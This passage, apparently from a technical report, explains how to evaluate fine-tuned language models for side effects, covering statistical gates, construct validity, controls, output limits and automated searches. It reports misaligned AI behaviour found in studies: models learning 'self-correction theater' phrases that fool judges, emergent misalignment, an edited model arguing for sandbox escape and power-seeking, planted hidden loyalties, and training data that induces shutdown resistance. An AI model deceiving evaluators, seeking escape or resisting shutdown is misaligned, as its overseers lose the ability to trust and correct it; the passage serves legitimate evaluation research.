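A model can meet a sensible margin on average while doing worse in one kind of case. In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) tested a system that looks up passages in a specialist collection and adds them to a user's question before a language model answers it. The system changes the prompt rather than the weights, but like fine-tuning, it might make answers worse on unrelated subjects. O'Hare fixed a margin of 0.25 on a quality scale from 0 to 5. On 60 general questions, one model's score changed by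 +0.05, with an interval from 0.00 to +0.13, so it met the margin.

That pass is weaker evidence than it looks. Both versions got the same mark on 58 of the 60 questions, and the average was 4.95 out of 5 even without the added passages. Scores this close to full marks produce a narrow interval, but the questions may have been too easy to reveal damage.

In a second test with five models, the average change was −0.05, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.00. O'Hare had also named a worst case in advance, off-topic questions to which the system added passages by mistake. Across 40 comparisons of this kind, the change was −0.23, with an interval from −0.63 to +0.05. The loss isn't significant, but the interval doesn't rule out a loss of 0.25, and O'Hare reports that the test failed to establish equivalence. With similar variation between questions, about 150 comparisons would probably have been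 enough if the true change were zero. If the true change is −0.23, showing that the loss is smaller than 0.25 would take more than 20,000.

An average can also hide losses on individual questions. In the literature on updating models, a negative flip is a question that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test questions that are negative flips. The change in score is the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate. For the support assistant, that is 4.7% minus 5.3%, which gives the loss of 0.6 points.

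In Singh's collection, 12.0% of marks typically changed, while the score typically changed by 2.2 points. In 145 of the comparisons the two versions had the same score, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The most extreme case was a 198-question test on one subject, where compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right, leaving the score unchanged.

*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that fine-tuning a model again on old and new data together causes many negative flips, even as overall performance improves. Researchers have reduced these flips by training the new model to imitate the old one, by combining several models, or by choosing between the old and new answers case by case. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) reports that researchers also use the negative flip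 rate to measure what language models lose through version updates and preference training.

A company could therefore add a limit on negative flips to its gate. The limit should be above zero, because the same model may give different answers on different hardware, or when it processes a question alongside different questions. Running the base model twice shows how many flips to expect without fine-tuning. What the flipped questions have in common may matter more than their number. If the assistant's 21 newly wrong answers are scattered across subjects, they may be noise, but if 15 of them concern consumer law, a company that handles warranty claims should investigate.

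### What happens with many criteria

The more criteria a gate has, the more often it commits whichever error its rule is prone to. Under a significance rule with a 2.5% false-alarm rate per axis, an undamaged model fails a gate with six independent axes 14% of the time. Dividing the 2.5% threshold by six would correct this, but with 400 paired questions per axis, a model with a 3-point loss on one axis would pass that axis's test 77% of the time instead of 53%.

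A non-inferiority rule risks failing good models. If an undamaged model has an 80% chance of passing each of six independent tests, it has only a 26% chance of passing them all. Raising the chance of passing all six to 80% requires about 96% power on each test, which takes 3,500 paired questions per axis instead of 2,000. The problem is smaller when scores on the axes tend to rise and fall together.

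This kind of gate doesn't need stricter tests to prevent false passes if the model has to pass every criterion, as on Konrad and colleagues' card. A model that has lost too much on one axis has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the test for that axis, whatever its results on the other five.

The situation is different when researchers make a separate claim about each result. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether compressed code-writing models were non-inferior to higher-precision versions at four sizes, with a margin of 3 points. It corrected for the number of tests with Holm's method, which applies the strictest threshold to the strongest result and relaxes it step by step for the others. To pass, a result needed an adjusted *p*-value below 0.05. The 3-billion-parameter model was well below that, but the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models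 both came out at 0.051. At least one of those two would have passed without the correction.

Spreading a fixed number of questions over more axes makes each test under a significance rule less likely to detect damage, so the company may never find out about it. Under a non-inferiority rule, each test still passes at most 2.5% of models whose loss exceeds the margin, but more undamaged models fail, and the company then has to pay for more questions or hold back a good model.

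## Whether the evaluation measures the property that was changed

Enlarging a test makes its score more precise, but it can't correct the score if the test measures the wrong thing, as when a refusal test counts apologies instead of refusals.

After fine-tuning, it is easy to confuse the property the developer meant to change, the property the score measures, and what the training changed. Suppose a company wants its assistant to admit when it is unsure, trains it on replies that do so, and then counts how many of its replies include "I'm not certain". The company meant to teach the assistant to recognise gaps in its knowledge, but the count only measures how often it uses a phrase. The assistant may have learned to add that phrase to a third of its replies, whether or not they are correct, and the company would still report that the assistant had become more open about uncertainty.

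Construct validity is how well a score reflects the property it is taken to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. A benchmark can fail because the task doesn't represent the phenomenon or because the metric doesn't capture performance on the task. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity. A company that uses a published benchmark therefore can't assume that anyone has checked what it measures.

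### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

Medicine has a well-documented case of a score that improved while the property people cared about got worse. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors hoped that drugs that suppress these beats would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. Patients first tried a drug, and only those whose irregular beats it suppressed entered the main trial, where investigators randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Of 2,309 patients, 1,727 entered the main trial.

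*Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

| Outcome | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The investigators stopped this part of the trial. The heart recordings were accurate, and the drugs did suppress the irregular beats. Every patient in the table had passed the heartbeat test before the comparison began. But suppressing the irregular beats did not improve survival. Checking for other side effects would not have helped much, because the investigators later found no difference between the groups in non-lethal problems such as fainting and heart failure.

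Irregular heartbeats predicted death among untreated patients, but they were not a good measure of whether a treatment worked. The same problem arises with fine-tuning. Among models that haven't been trained to hedge, those that hedge more may well be better at judging what they know. Training a model to hedge can make it hedge more often without improving that judgement. If that happens, a benchmark that relies on hedging will overrate the model, even if it ranked the untrained models correctly.

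### Learning the wording of self-correction

In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to train small language models to check their own work, admit uncertainty and use feedback. Three larger models produced 1,085 training examples in four stages, which included a warm first draft, a more rigorous treatment and a critique. Sadasivan then trained Qwen3-0.6B on these examples using low-rank adapters.

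The first results looked excellent. The model gained 15.3 points on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and 33.9 points on a "Meta-Cognitive Awareness Score", for which Claude Opus 4.6 judged how well 500 answers handled uncertainty. Its rate of self-verification was close to the maximum. Sadasivan drafted a paper based on these numbers but rechecked them before releasing it.

The HumanEval software had stopped each answer after 512 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Sadasivan doubled the limit.

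| Output limit | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 tokens | 14.6% | 29.9% | +15.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 36.0% | 28.0% | −8.0 points |

With a limit higher than 512 tokens, the base model solved 35 more problems and the trained model 3 fewer, so the base model had probably been running out of room for its code. Sadasivan says the trained model ran out of room because it wrote long passages of reasoning, but that would have lowered its score at 512 tokens, not raised it. On either explanation, the original score depended on whether an answer fitted within 512 tokens as well as on whether the code worked.

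No statistical rule from the previous section would have caught this. At 512 tokens the trained model solved 25 more problems than the base model, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The test at 1,024 tokens clearly shows that the gain disappeared, but the 8-point loss is less certain. That loss is 13 problems, which would be significant only if the two models' results differed on fewer than about 40 of the 164 problems.

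The gain in judged self-awareness came instead from how the judge scored the two versions. The judge received different instructions for each, and it counted the hedging phrases from the training data as evidence of good judgement whether or not the model used them in the right places. With identical instructions and settings, the base model scored 12.39 out of 25 and the trained model 12.07.

Sadasivan also told each model that its first answer was wrong and checked whether it could then find the right one. The base model did so 10.5% of the time and the trained model 7.5%. The 3-point difference could be chance, since the test had only a few hundred conversations, but there is no sign that training improved self-correction. The trained model had learned to use phrases such as "let me reconsider" without learning to correct its answers, which Sadasivan calls "self-correction theater". It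 would score well on a test that counts such phrases.

Larger models did no better. On a revised set of coding tests, Qwen3-1.7B fell from 83.5% to 67.7% after fine-tuning, and Sadasivan found that 89% of the training answers were English essays instead of code. Gemma 4 E2B was trained on French cooking, and its coverage of the required facts fell from 45.2% to 37.9%, although its training answers contained the right facts. This is a single-author report, and its largest model has about 2.3 billion parameters, so models above that size might learn more than the wording.

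### A skill measured on the same scale as the damage

A threshold fixed in advance can still rest on an unsuitable measure. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for a way to prevent emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow training. Nadaf compared the internal activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct when prompts described the same speaker as reckless and as careful, and picked out a few directions in which the activations differed.

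Fine-tuning on bad advice normally led this model to give misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed those directions from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

Nadaf had also required the model to keep, to within 5 points, the narrow skill that the fine-tuning taught. In this experiment the skill was giving bad advice on the trained subject, and the requirement was meant to show that the repair hadn't simply stopped the model from learning. The skill score fell from 0.902 to 0.000, which Nadaf reports as a failure.

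The skill score used the same alignment ratings as the misalignment rate, but with a different cut-off and set of answers. A model showed the skill by giving answers with low alignment ratings. Any repair that made all its answers safer would therefore improve the misalignment rate but worsen the skill score, so the gate was very unlikely to pass a successful repair of this kind.

Nadaf also tried restricting the weight updates. With one restriction, the misalignment rate was 26.6% and the skill score was 0.819. With another, they were 11.5% and 0.507. Skill and misalignment would fall together like this if both numbers came from one scale, but also if reckless advice on one subject is part of the same disposition as broad misalignment, which Nadaf considers plausible.

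A separate test, such as asking the repaired model to write as a reckless character, could help decide between these explanations. Nadaf didn't run such a test on this repair but did on another, which kept training from changing certain directions in the weights. With that repair, the model's score for portraying a bad author fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while an equally strict restriction on random directions left it at 9.56. That repair, at least, had a drawback that didn't depend on the alignment ratings.

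### Testing the right model

Before interpreting a score, an evaluator should confirm that it came from the trained model. One team trained Qwen3.6-27B to score lower on two detectors, one for fabricated answers and one for weak reasoning, and then ran both detectors on four checkpoints. The scores were identical to the last digit. The saved adapter's parameter names differed slightly from those the loading software expected, so the software had loaded only the base model, without reporting an error. The team lost about ten hours of evaluation work.

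If an evaluation mistakenly compares a model with itself, a gate can easily miss the error, because the model would meet any non-inferiority margin and, apart from random variation, have no negative flips. It would fail only a criterion that requires an improvement.

The team now compares the two versions' raw outputs on a test input before each evaluation. The largest difference was 0.000 before the repair and 0.654 afterwards. This check shows that some adapter is active but not that it is the right one, so it also helps to compare the loaded file's hash with that of the file training produced. The detectors' scores still hardly moved after the repair, but the evaluation was now testing the trained model.

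### Positive and negative controls

A flat score is weak evidence that the property didn't change unless the evaluation has detected the change in a model known to have it, called a positive control. The support company could create one by training a copy of its assistant on a few hundred replies that agree with false claims, then run its planned evaluation on the copy. If the score doesn't move, the evaluation isn't useful for detecting this change. If it moves by 60 points, the company knows only that the evaluation detects severe damage, so it should also test copies with milder training.

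*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests a tool that describes in words how a fine-tuned model's activations differ from the base model's. As a positive control, the researchers used models with a planted secret word and checked whether the tool mentioned it. For Qwen2.5-7B, an improved version of the tool named the right word 35.8% of the time on average, up from 9.2%, and it rarely found "flag" or "flame". So if the tool finds nothing in a new model, that is weak evidence that there is nothing to find.

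The researchers also counted mentions of the wrong word. Most wrong words came up less than 2% of the time, but "snow" appeared in up to 12.6% of the improved tool's descriptions of models with a different secret. A positive control can't reveal this kind of error, so an evaluator also needs a negative control, a model without the change.

A negative control trained on the same amount of harmless data can separate the effect of particular training data from the effect of training itself, which the untouched base model can't do. Nadaf measured how far training on four subjects raised the log-probability of misaligned answers. Bad advice raised it by 128.2 units and harmless data by 115.2, so about nine-tenths of the increase had nothing to do with the advice being bad. A judge that read the models' answers rated 26.9% of them misaligned after the bad advice and 1.0% after the harmless data.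 Without the model trained on harmless data, the log-probabilities would have looked like strong evidence of misalignment.

Controls can also mislead if they differ from the real case in anything other than the property under test. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) tests whether a language model's behaviour reveals which sentences were in its training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the test scored 0.83 when it compared 12 famous sentences with copies that differed by one word, and 0.94 when it compared them with newly written sentences. The new sentences were harder for the model to predict, possibly for reasons unrelated to whether they were in its training data. The figures are rough because the test used only 12 famous sentences.

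### Output limits, formats and scoring rules

A single setting reversed Sadasivan's result. An evaluator can look for such settings by changing one setting at a time and rerunning both versions of the model.

Output limits matter especially after fine-tuning, because training often changes how much a model writes. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compares two training methods on the same small model. On one set of questions, the reasoning reached the limit 25.7% of the time with one method and 12.5% with the other. As their evaluation plan required, the researchers presented the comparison as descriptive only, because it reflected both the quality of the answers and how often the model reached the limit.

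Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four models the same problems with token limits from 64 to 4,096. On GSM8K, LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 62.4% at 256 tokens and GPT-OSS 20B scored 48.6%, but GPT-OSS led at 4,096 with 94.9%. On harder maths problems, GPT-OSS had the best overall score at 4,096, but Qwen-3 32B did best on the problems that all four models had finished. The overall score may be the right one to use if customers will face the same limit. Scores on the finished problems are more informative about mathematical ability, although those problems tend to be easier.

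Guedes de Souza and Panisson also report that on 3% to 19% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, a model's finished answer went from right to wrong at a higher limit. They attribute this to overthinking, but they used settings meant to make the output deterministic, so a model that had finished its answer at the lower limit should have written the same answer at the higher one. Random variation between runs seems a likelier cause, and it is another reason to run the base model twice.

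The simplest remedy is to raise the token limit until the results stop changing. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising it from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In another test, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none of 1,319 answers and harmed one.

When raising the token limit is impractical, an evaluator can estimate how much the limit affects the pass rate. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) multiplies the share of answers that hit the limit by the difference in pass rate between those answers and the complete ones, and flags any product of 0.04 or more. For one model, the product was 0.957 × 0.31, or about 0.30. After the researchers raised the limit to 24,287 tokens, it was 0.081 × 0.28, or about 0.02. The product is an upper bound on the limit's effect, since some of the unfinished answers would have been wrong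 anyway. In a comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning, both versions need this check.

Answer format can also create a gain. If the marking software looks for answers inside a box, a model that learns to use the box will score higher even if its answers are no better. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy rose far more under strict marking, which accepted only the trained format, than under lenient marking. It also cites a review of seven papers on reinforcement learning, most of which reported base-model scores below the official scores, partly because of answer format. A starting score that is too low makes any gain look larger. Using both strict and lenient marking before and after fine-tuning shows how much of a gain comes from format.

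Changing the scoring rules can change how models rank, even when their predictions stay the same. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) applies different scoring rules to the same saved predictions from several models that extract relationships, such as who works for whom, from documents. In 13 of 57 checks, two models changed places. Ten of these changes came from the choice between a fixed confidence threshold of 0.5 and each model's usual threshold. The most prominent of the other three came from a corrected answer key, which turned one model's clear lead into a tie.

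The audit followed a registered plan, but the plan had 147 amendments and the list of changed rankings was exploratory. Many of the checks involved the same models, so the ten changes aren't independent findings. Lu and colleagues also used retrained copies instead of the published models. Even the released versions, run with their own software, scored 3.6 to 10 points below their published results. The audit shows that rankings can change this way, but its rate of 13 in 57 shouldn't be applied to chatbots.

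Their paper also contains a simple rule that does carry over. Suppose one model leads another by *L* points, and a change of settings moves their scores by *s*₁ and *s*₂ points in either direction. The lead can't reverse if

*L* > *s*₁ + *s*₂.

In Sadasivan's test, doubling the limit changed the base model's score by 21.4 points and the trained model's by 1.9. Those changes total 23.3 points, well above the 15.3-point lead. The hypothetical support assistant leads its base model by 8 points on ticket accuracy. If no reasonable change of format moves either model's score by more than 3 points, such a change couldn't erase that lead, because the two shifts would total at most 6 points.

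### A second, independent measure

An evaluation can pass all these checks and still measure the wrong property, as the heart recordings in the drug trial would have. The remaining protection is to measure the property in a different way. Sadasivan did this by testing whether the model could recover from a mistake rather than whether it talked about mistakes.

The second measure should have different weaknesses from the first. Two judges with the same rubric may both give hedging high scores. The support company would learn more by checking each warranty length its assistant mentions against the company's sales records. It should also read full replies because, according to *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a yes-or-no test can miss changes that appear only in longer answers.

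New questions provide some independence, though less than a new kind of test. Sadasivan later built a detector that used a model's activations to tell its right answers about cooking from its wrong ones. On the 100 questions used to develop it, the detector scored 0.683 in cross-validation, where 0.5 is guessing. On 193 new questions it scored 0.516, so the first score would have misled anyone who relied on it. The new questions were also harder (the model answered 28% correctly, compared with 58% before), which may partly explain the drop.

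### What else would produce the same score

Another useful check is to ask what the score would look like if the training had not worked as intended. One of Sadasivan's criteria required a model to sound confident at least 15 percentage points less often when it was wrong than when it was right. SmolLM2, another small model, reached a difference of 18.8 points, but Sadasivan didn't count this as a pass. Only 9 of its 193 answers were right, so a single right answer could move the result by 11 points. It also scored 0.519 at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is close to guessing.

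Gains from reinforcement learning often have more than one explanation. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) points out that under an output limit, a single accuracy figure mixes finishing within the limit, answering reliably and solving new kinds of problem. It counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finished eight attempts at the problem and got all of them wrong.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the base model solved all 29 at least once, and about 24% of its individual attempts were correct. Training made the model more reliable on these problems, which helps a customer who asks only once, but it didn't teach the model to solve any that it couldn't solve before.

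### Whether the second measure needs checking too

One objection is that the second measure may also be invalid. Checking it requires a third measure, which also needs checking, so a team could keep adding measures and never release a model.

A second measure can be useful without being perfect, as long as it tends to fail in different cases from the first. Suppose each measure has a 20% chance of showing an improvement that isn't there. If their errors are independent, both will do so only 4% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 12%, and if the measures always fail together, it is 20%. Most of a second measure's value therefore depends on its errors being independent of the first's, which a team has to judge from how the two measures work. When the measures disagree, the team can't yet claim an improvement, because it doesn't know which one is wrong.

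Comparing an evaluation with several other tests can provide further evidence of what it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses two ideas that go back to the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl in 1955. Scores on tests of the same property should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and more closely than scores on tests of different properties (discriminant validity). If two maths benchmarks agree with each other no better than either agrees with a geography quiz, they probably measure general success on benchmarks. But these patterns come from comparing many models, and training one model to do well on one test can break them, as with hedging phrases.

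Sometimes the chain ends at something a team can check directly, such as whether code runs or how long a customer's warranty lasts according to the company's records. These checks cover only part of what people mean by honesty or good judgement, and the most important outcomes may take too long to observe before a release. In the heart trial, the count of deaths needed no further validation, but the investigators had to follow patients for ten months to get it.

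## Searching for changes nobody listed

Every check in the previous section starts with a property that somebody has named. The alternative is to give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same prompts and compare their responses to find what has changed. OpenAI's hands-on testers did something like this when they felt that the April 2025 update was slightly off, but they had no numbers to support that impression. A more systematic search has to describe the change and show that it is real.

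### Turning a comparison into a test

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, by Quintin Pope and colleagues, describes an automated search with six steps.

1. **Group the prompts.** The researchers used three collections. Persona has 135 categories of statements that a person might agree or disagree with, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect". TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and BOLD has 23,679 openings of Wikipedia sentences, written to test for social bias. Persona's categories served as groups, and software sorted the other two collections by topic.
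2. **Sample both models.** Each model answers the same prompts with the same settings, in at most 112 tokens.
3. **Propose a difference.** For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and describes how they differ.
4. **Test the description blind.** A second model, the judge, sees the description and an answer to a prompt that GPT-5 has not seen. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the base model.
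5. **Limit false discoveries.** A statistical test decides which descriptions help the judge more than chance would.
6. **Summarise.** GPT-5 sorts the surviving descriptions into themes.

The blind test produces an AUC, the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen answer from the base model higher than a randomly chosen answer from the new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

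Without the fifth step, about seven of 135 descriptions would pass at a 5% threshold even if the two models were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *M* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *i* for which

*p*ᵢ ≤ 0.05 × *i*/*M*.

It then accepts the first *i* descriptions. On average, at most 5% of the accepted descriptions should be false. Holm's method is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false result. The looser rule suits a search, as long as someone checks the findings again.

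The search costs about 9 cents per description in fees for the outside models, or roughly $18 for all 200 groups, plus the cost of running the two models being compared.

### Planted personas

To test the search, the researchers planted changes for it to find. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer like a person with a particular trait, such as an interest in music or a belief in Hinduism, and compared it with the same model without that instruction. They did this for 36 personas, four times each. The search used prompts written for all 36, but the results below leave out the prompts written for the planted persona.

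Every run produced at least one description that a separate model recognised as the planted persona. On average, 65% of the prompt groups did. This model's decisions were about as reliable as a person's. On a sample of 60 descriptions, it agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

The method often missed the harder personas. Only 10% of the groups revealed opposition to LGBTQ rights, which Gemini rarely voiced even when told to. Support for gun rights showed up in 46% of the groups, because it appeared only when the prompts touched on a related subject.

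This is a positive control for large changes, because an instruction to adopt a persona affects almost every answer. The average AUC was 0.94. In the real interventions that the researchers examined next, the average AUC for accepted descriptions ranged from 0.58 to 0.74.

### Three real interventions

The table shows how many descriptions passed the blind test, averaged over three runs.

| Intervention | Persona (135 groups) | BOLD (50 groups) | TruthfulQA (15 groups) |
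|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten factual edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

(The paper's running text swaps BOLD and TruthfulQA, but TruthfulQA had only 15 groups and can't have produced 25 findings.)

**Reasoning distillation** means training a model on another model's written reasoning. The researchers compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model. The distilled model reasoned step by step, stayed on the subject and more often rejected deception and harm, while the original drifted into anecdotes and contradicted itself. Many of these changes are improvements, and some probably reflect the difference between a raw text predictor and an assistant.

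The search also found changes that a yes/no score missed. On statements about narcissism, the probability of agreeing rose by only 0.036. But the new model analysed the statements instead of bluntly accepting or rejecting them, and a description of this difference had an AUC of 0.90.

The factual edits are the clearest case of an unlisted side effect. The researchers made ten edits to Llama-3-8B with ROME, a method that replaces single facts by changing a model's weights. One edit changed the place of death of Abel Seyler, an eighteenth-century theatre director, to Tirana, Albania, and another placed a man's death in Tajikistan. The edits worked by the usual measure, since accuracy on the edited facts rose from 36% to 98%. The yes/no scores on Persona moved by an average of only 0.015.

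The free text had changed much more. Given the start of a sentence about an actor, the edited model often described the actor as a political exile or prisoner with some connection to Albania or the Soviet Union. The description of this change had an AUC of 0.88 on prompts of that kind but only 0.56 on others, so the change was concentrated in those prompts. The edited model also brought Belarus and human rights into unrelated answers, and replied to personal statements with psychological diagnoses and questionnaire items.

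The edited model also seemed more willing to justify deception and seeking power. On statements about escaping a "sandbox", or restricted test environment, it more often treated the restriction as imprisonment and argued for escape. The evidence for this is weaker, because that description had an AUC of 0.58, meaning the judge would put a pair of answers in the right order 58% of the time.

**The unlearning model** was a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. The search found nothing on Persona and almost nothing on TruthfulQA. On BOLD, it found that the model more often left blanks, gave vague completions or got people's roles wrong. None of the accepted descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was mild, with AUCs no higher than 0.64.

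### Good benchmark scores, worse answers

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia, to find out which tools help an investigator discover them. The models were useful for this only if they had no other obvious peculiarities, so the researchers also looked for side effects of the training.

The researchers first had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for behaviour that nobody had planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts, the model under investigation finished its reply and then wrote the user's next message. Almost all of these transcripts came from models that had gone through one kind of training. They traced the problem to a bug in the data, where on average 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. After they corrected the data and retrained,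 the rate in the worst model fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the few remaining cases were false alarms.

They then tested three of the retrained models on four instruction-following benchmarks. On average, the models kept 95.4% of the original model's performance, so they would have passed a gate that allowed an average loss of up to 5%.

Comparing the models' outputs with the original's revealed other losses. The new models sometimes invented facts they couldn't know, such as their own number of parameters, and wandered off the subject. Once, a sexual term appeared in an unrelated answer. Sheshadri and colleagues regard such failures as normal for narrow fine-tuning of a fairly small model. They don't say how often the failures happened, so a developer can use the comparison to decide what to test, but not to judge how serious the damage is.

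### Predicting side effects before training

A team that could predict side effects from its training data would know what to add to its gate before training the model. This would have helped in a case Anthropic has reported, where a dataset of business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built a collection of 6,575 difficult cases. Each is a training set of about 150 examples that looks ordinary but makes a model show one of eight chosen behaviours more often, such as resisting shutdown, recommending drunk driving or writing as if it were the nineteenth century. The researchers found these sets using several automated methods. One set consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

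The researchers showed 64 of these to 25 machine-learning researchers, who chose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Four participants failed an attention check, so the results below cover the other 21.

| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset caused | Named the behaviour it was built to cause |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
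| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

Random guessing does so well in the first column because most datasets caused several behaviours. Resistance to shutdown, for instance, appeared after training on 67% of the datasets, so someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers beyond the intended behaviour were resistance to shutdown. The second column is therefore the better measure of skill.

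Even 57% may overstate what a developer could expect in practice, because the predictors were given a list of eight behaviours and told that the dataset caused at least one. In a harder test, Claude Opus 4.8 had to suggest four possible side effects without seeing the list. For 19% of the full collection, none of its suggestions matched the intended behaviour. The study also doesn't show how often a model would predict side effects for harmless data. But the search was designed to favour datasets whose effects were hard to predict, so ordinary datasets may be easier.

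Testing a small model may be more reliable than asking for a prediction. Ye and colleagues found all their datasets by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 82% of the datasets had the same effect on a 14-billion-parameter model. A team could train a small model on its data first, search that model for changes and add what it finds to the gate for the larger one. This method would still miss some effects, and some of the datasets failed to produce their effect when the researchers trained on them a second time.

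### Comparing word frequencies

Another proposal needs no judge at all. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, count how often each token appears in a model's output and rank the tokens from most to least common. They then fit the curve

*f*(*r*) = *C*/(*r* + *q*)ˢ,

where *f*(*r*) is the frequency of the token with rank *r*. The parameter *q* describes how flat the curve is among the most common tokens, *s* describes how steeply it falls, and *C* sets the overall scale.

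The curve fitted text from six companies' models well, but *q* differed between them, from 1.63 for Mistral Large to 3.69 for GPT-5.1. The uncertainty in each value was only 0.03 to 0.10, so a few thousand tokens could be enough to tell many of these models apart. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin suggest comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version in the same way, on the same prompts. A large change in *q* or *s* would be a reason to investigate.

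They have not tested this use and warn that it needs its own validation. Telling GPT-5.1 from Mistral Large is also easier than telling a model from its own fine-tuned version. The prompts would have to be identical, because the subject of a text affects the curve more than the choice of model does.

A more basic limit of the method is that the curve records how common the most frequent token is, the second most frequent and so on, but not which tokens these are. If the support assistant swapped "two years" and "five years" everywhere, the curve would be exactly the same. The comparison might well detect a model that repeats itself or answers everything with a single letter, but it would probably miss one that agrees with false statements in ordinary words.

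### What a search can still miss

A search uses a list of prompts and a judge instead of a list of measures, and either can miss changes. A team that had searched the unlearning model with only Persona prompts would have found no side effects. When Pope and colleagues tried two other judges, the average number of findings per prompt collection also changed, as follows:

| Intervention | Qwen3-Next (used above) | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5 nano |
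|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 52.7 | 53.3 | 44.7 |
| Ten factual edits | 29.3 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| Unlearning | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Every judge clearly detected the large change, but two of the three barely detected the mild one. The team could search again with new prompts and another judge, but any further search would have gaps too. In the earlier formula for the chance that a damaged model passes, 1 − *cd*, searching can raise *c*, the chance that the checks cover the damage, but not to 1.

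A set of prompts can find changes that nobody listed, because a prompt doesn't have to name the change it reveals. BOLD's prompts were designed to measure social bias, but they also exposed a model that described actors as Albanian dissidents. A gate with 200 carefully chosen criteria would almost certainly not have included one for that change. The scan that found models writing the user's next message wasn't designed to detect that behavior either.

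This advantage is smaller for rare behaviour. Suppose fine-tuning gives a model a habit that appears in 2% of its answers and never appeared before. GPT-5 reads 20 of the new model's answers, so it has only a 33% chance of seeing the habit even once. If it does describe the habit, and the judge recognises every instance but rates the other answers at random, the AUC is only 0.51. Pope and colleagues give a formula for the number of judgements needed to detect an AUC of *A*. For a single test at the 5% threshold with 80% power, it is

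*N* = (1.645 + 0.842)²/[3(*A* − 0.5)²].

For an AUC of 0.51, this comes to about 20,600, and the researchers used at most 400 per description. A test using only the judge's most extreme ratings would need fewer, but someone would first have to suspect that the change was rare.

The support assistant's habit is much more common, but only in replies to customers who say something false. If every customer in a group does so, a rise in agreement from 12% to 31% gives an AUC of about 0.6 under the same assumptions, and the search needs about 230 judgements. If only one in ten does, the AUC falls to about 0.51 and the search needs 100 times as many judgements. The company should therefore search with its own tickets and group those from mistaken customers separately, although to do this it must already have some suspicion of where the problem is.

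A search that judges single answers can't detect changes that develop over a conversation. Longer conversations help only if the investigator interprets them correctly. In one of the behaviours in *AuditBench*, a model becomes increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Some of the AI agents investigating it received summaries of Petri audits that described the rising enthusiasm directly, but mistook it for sycophancy.

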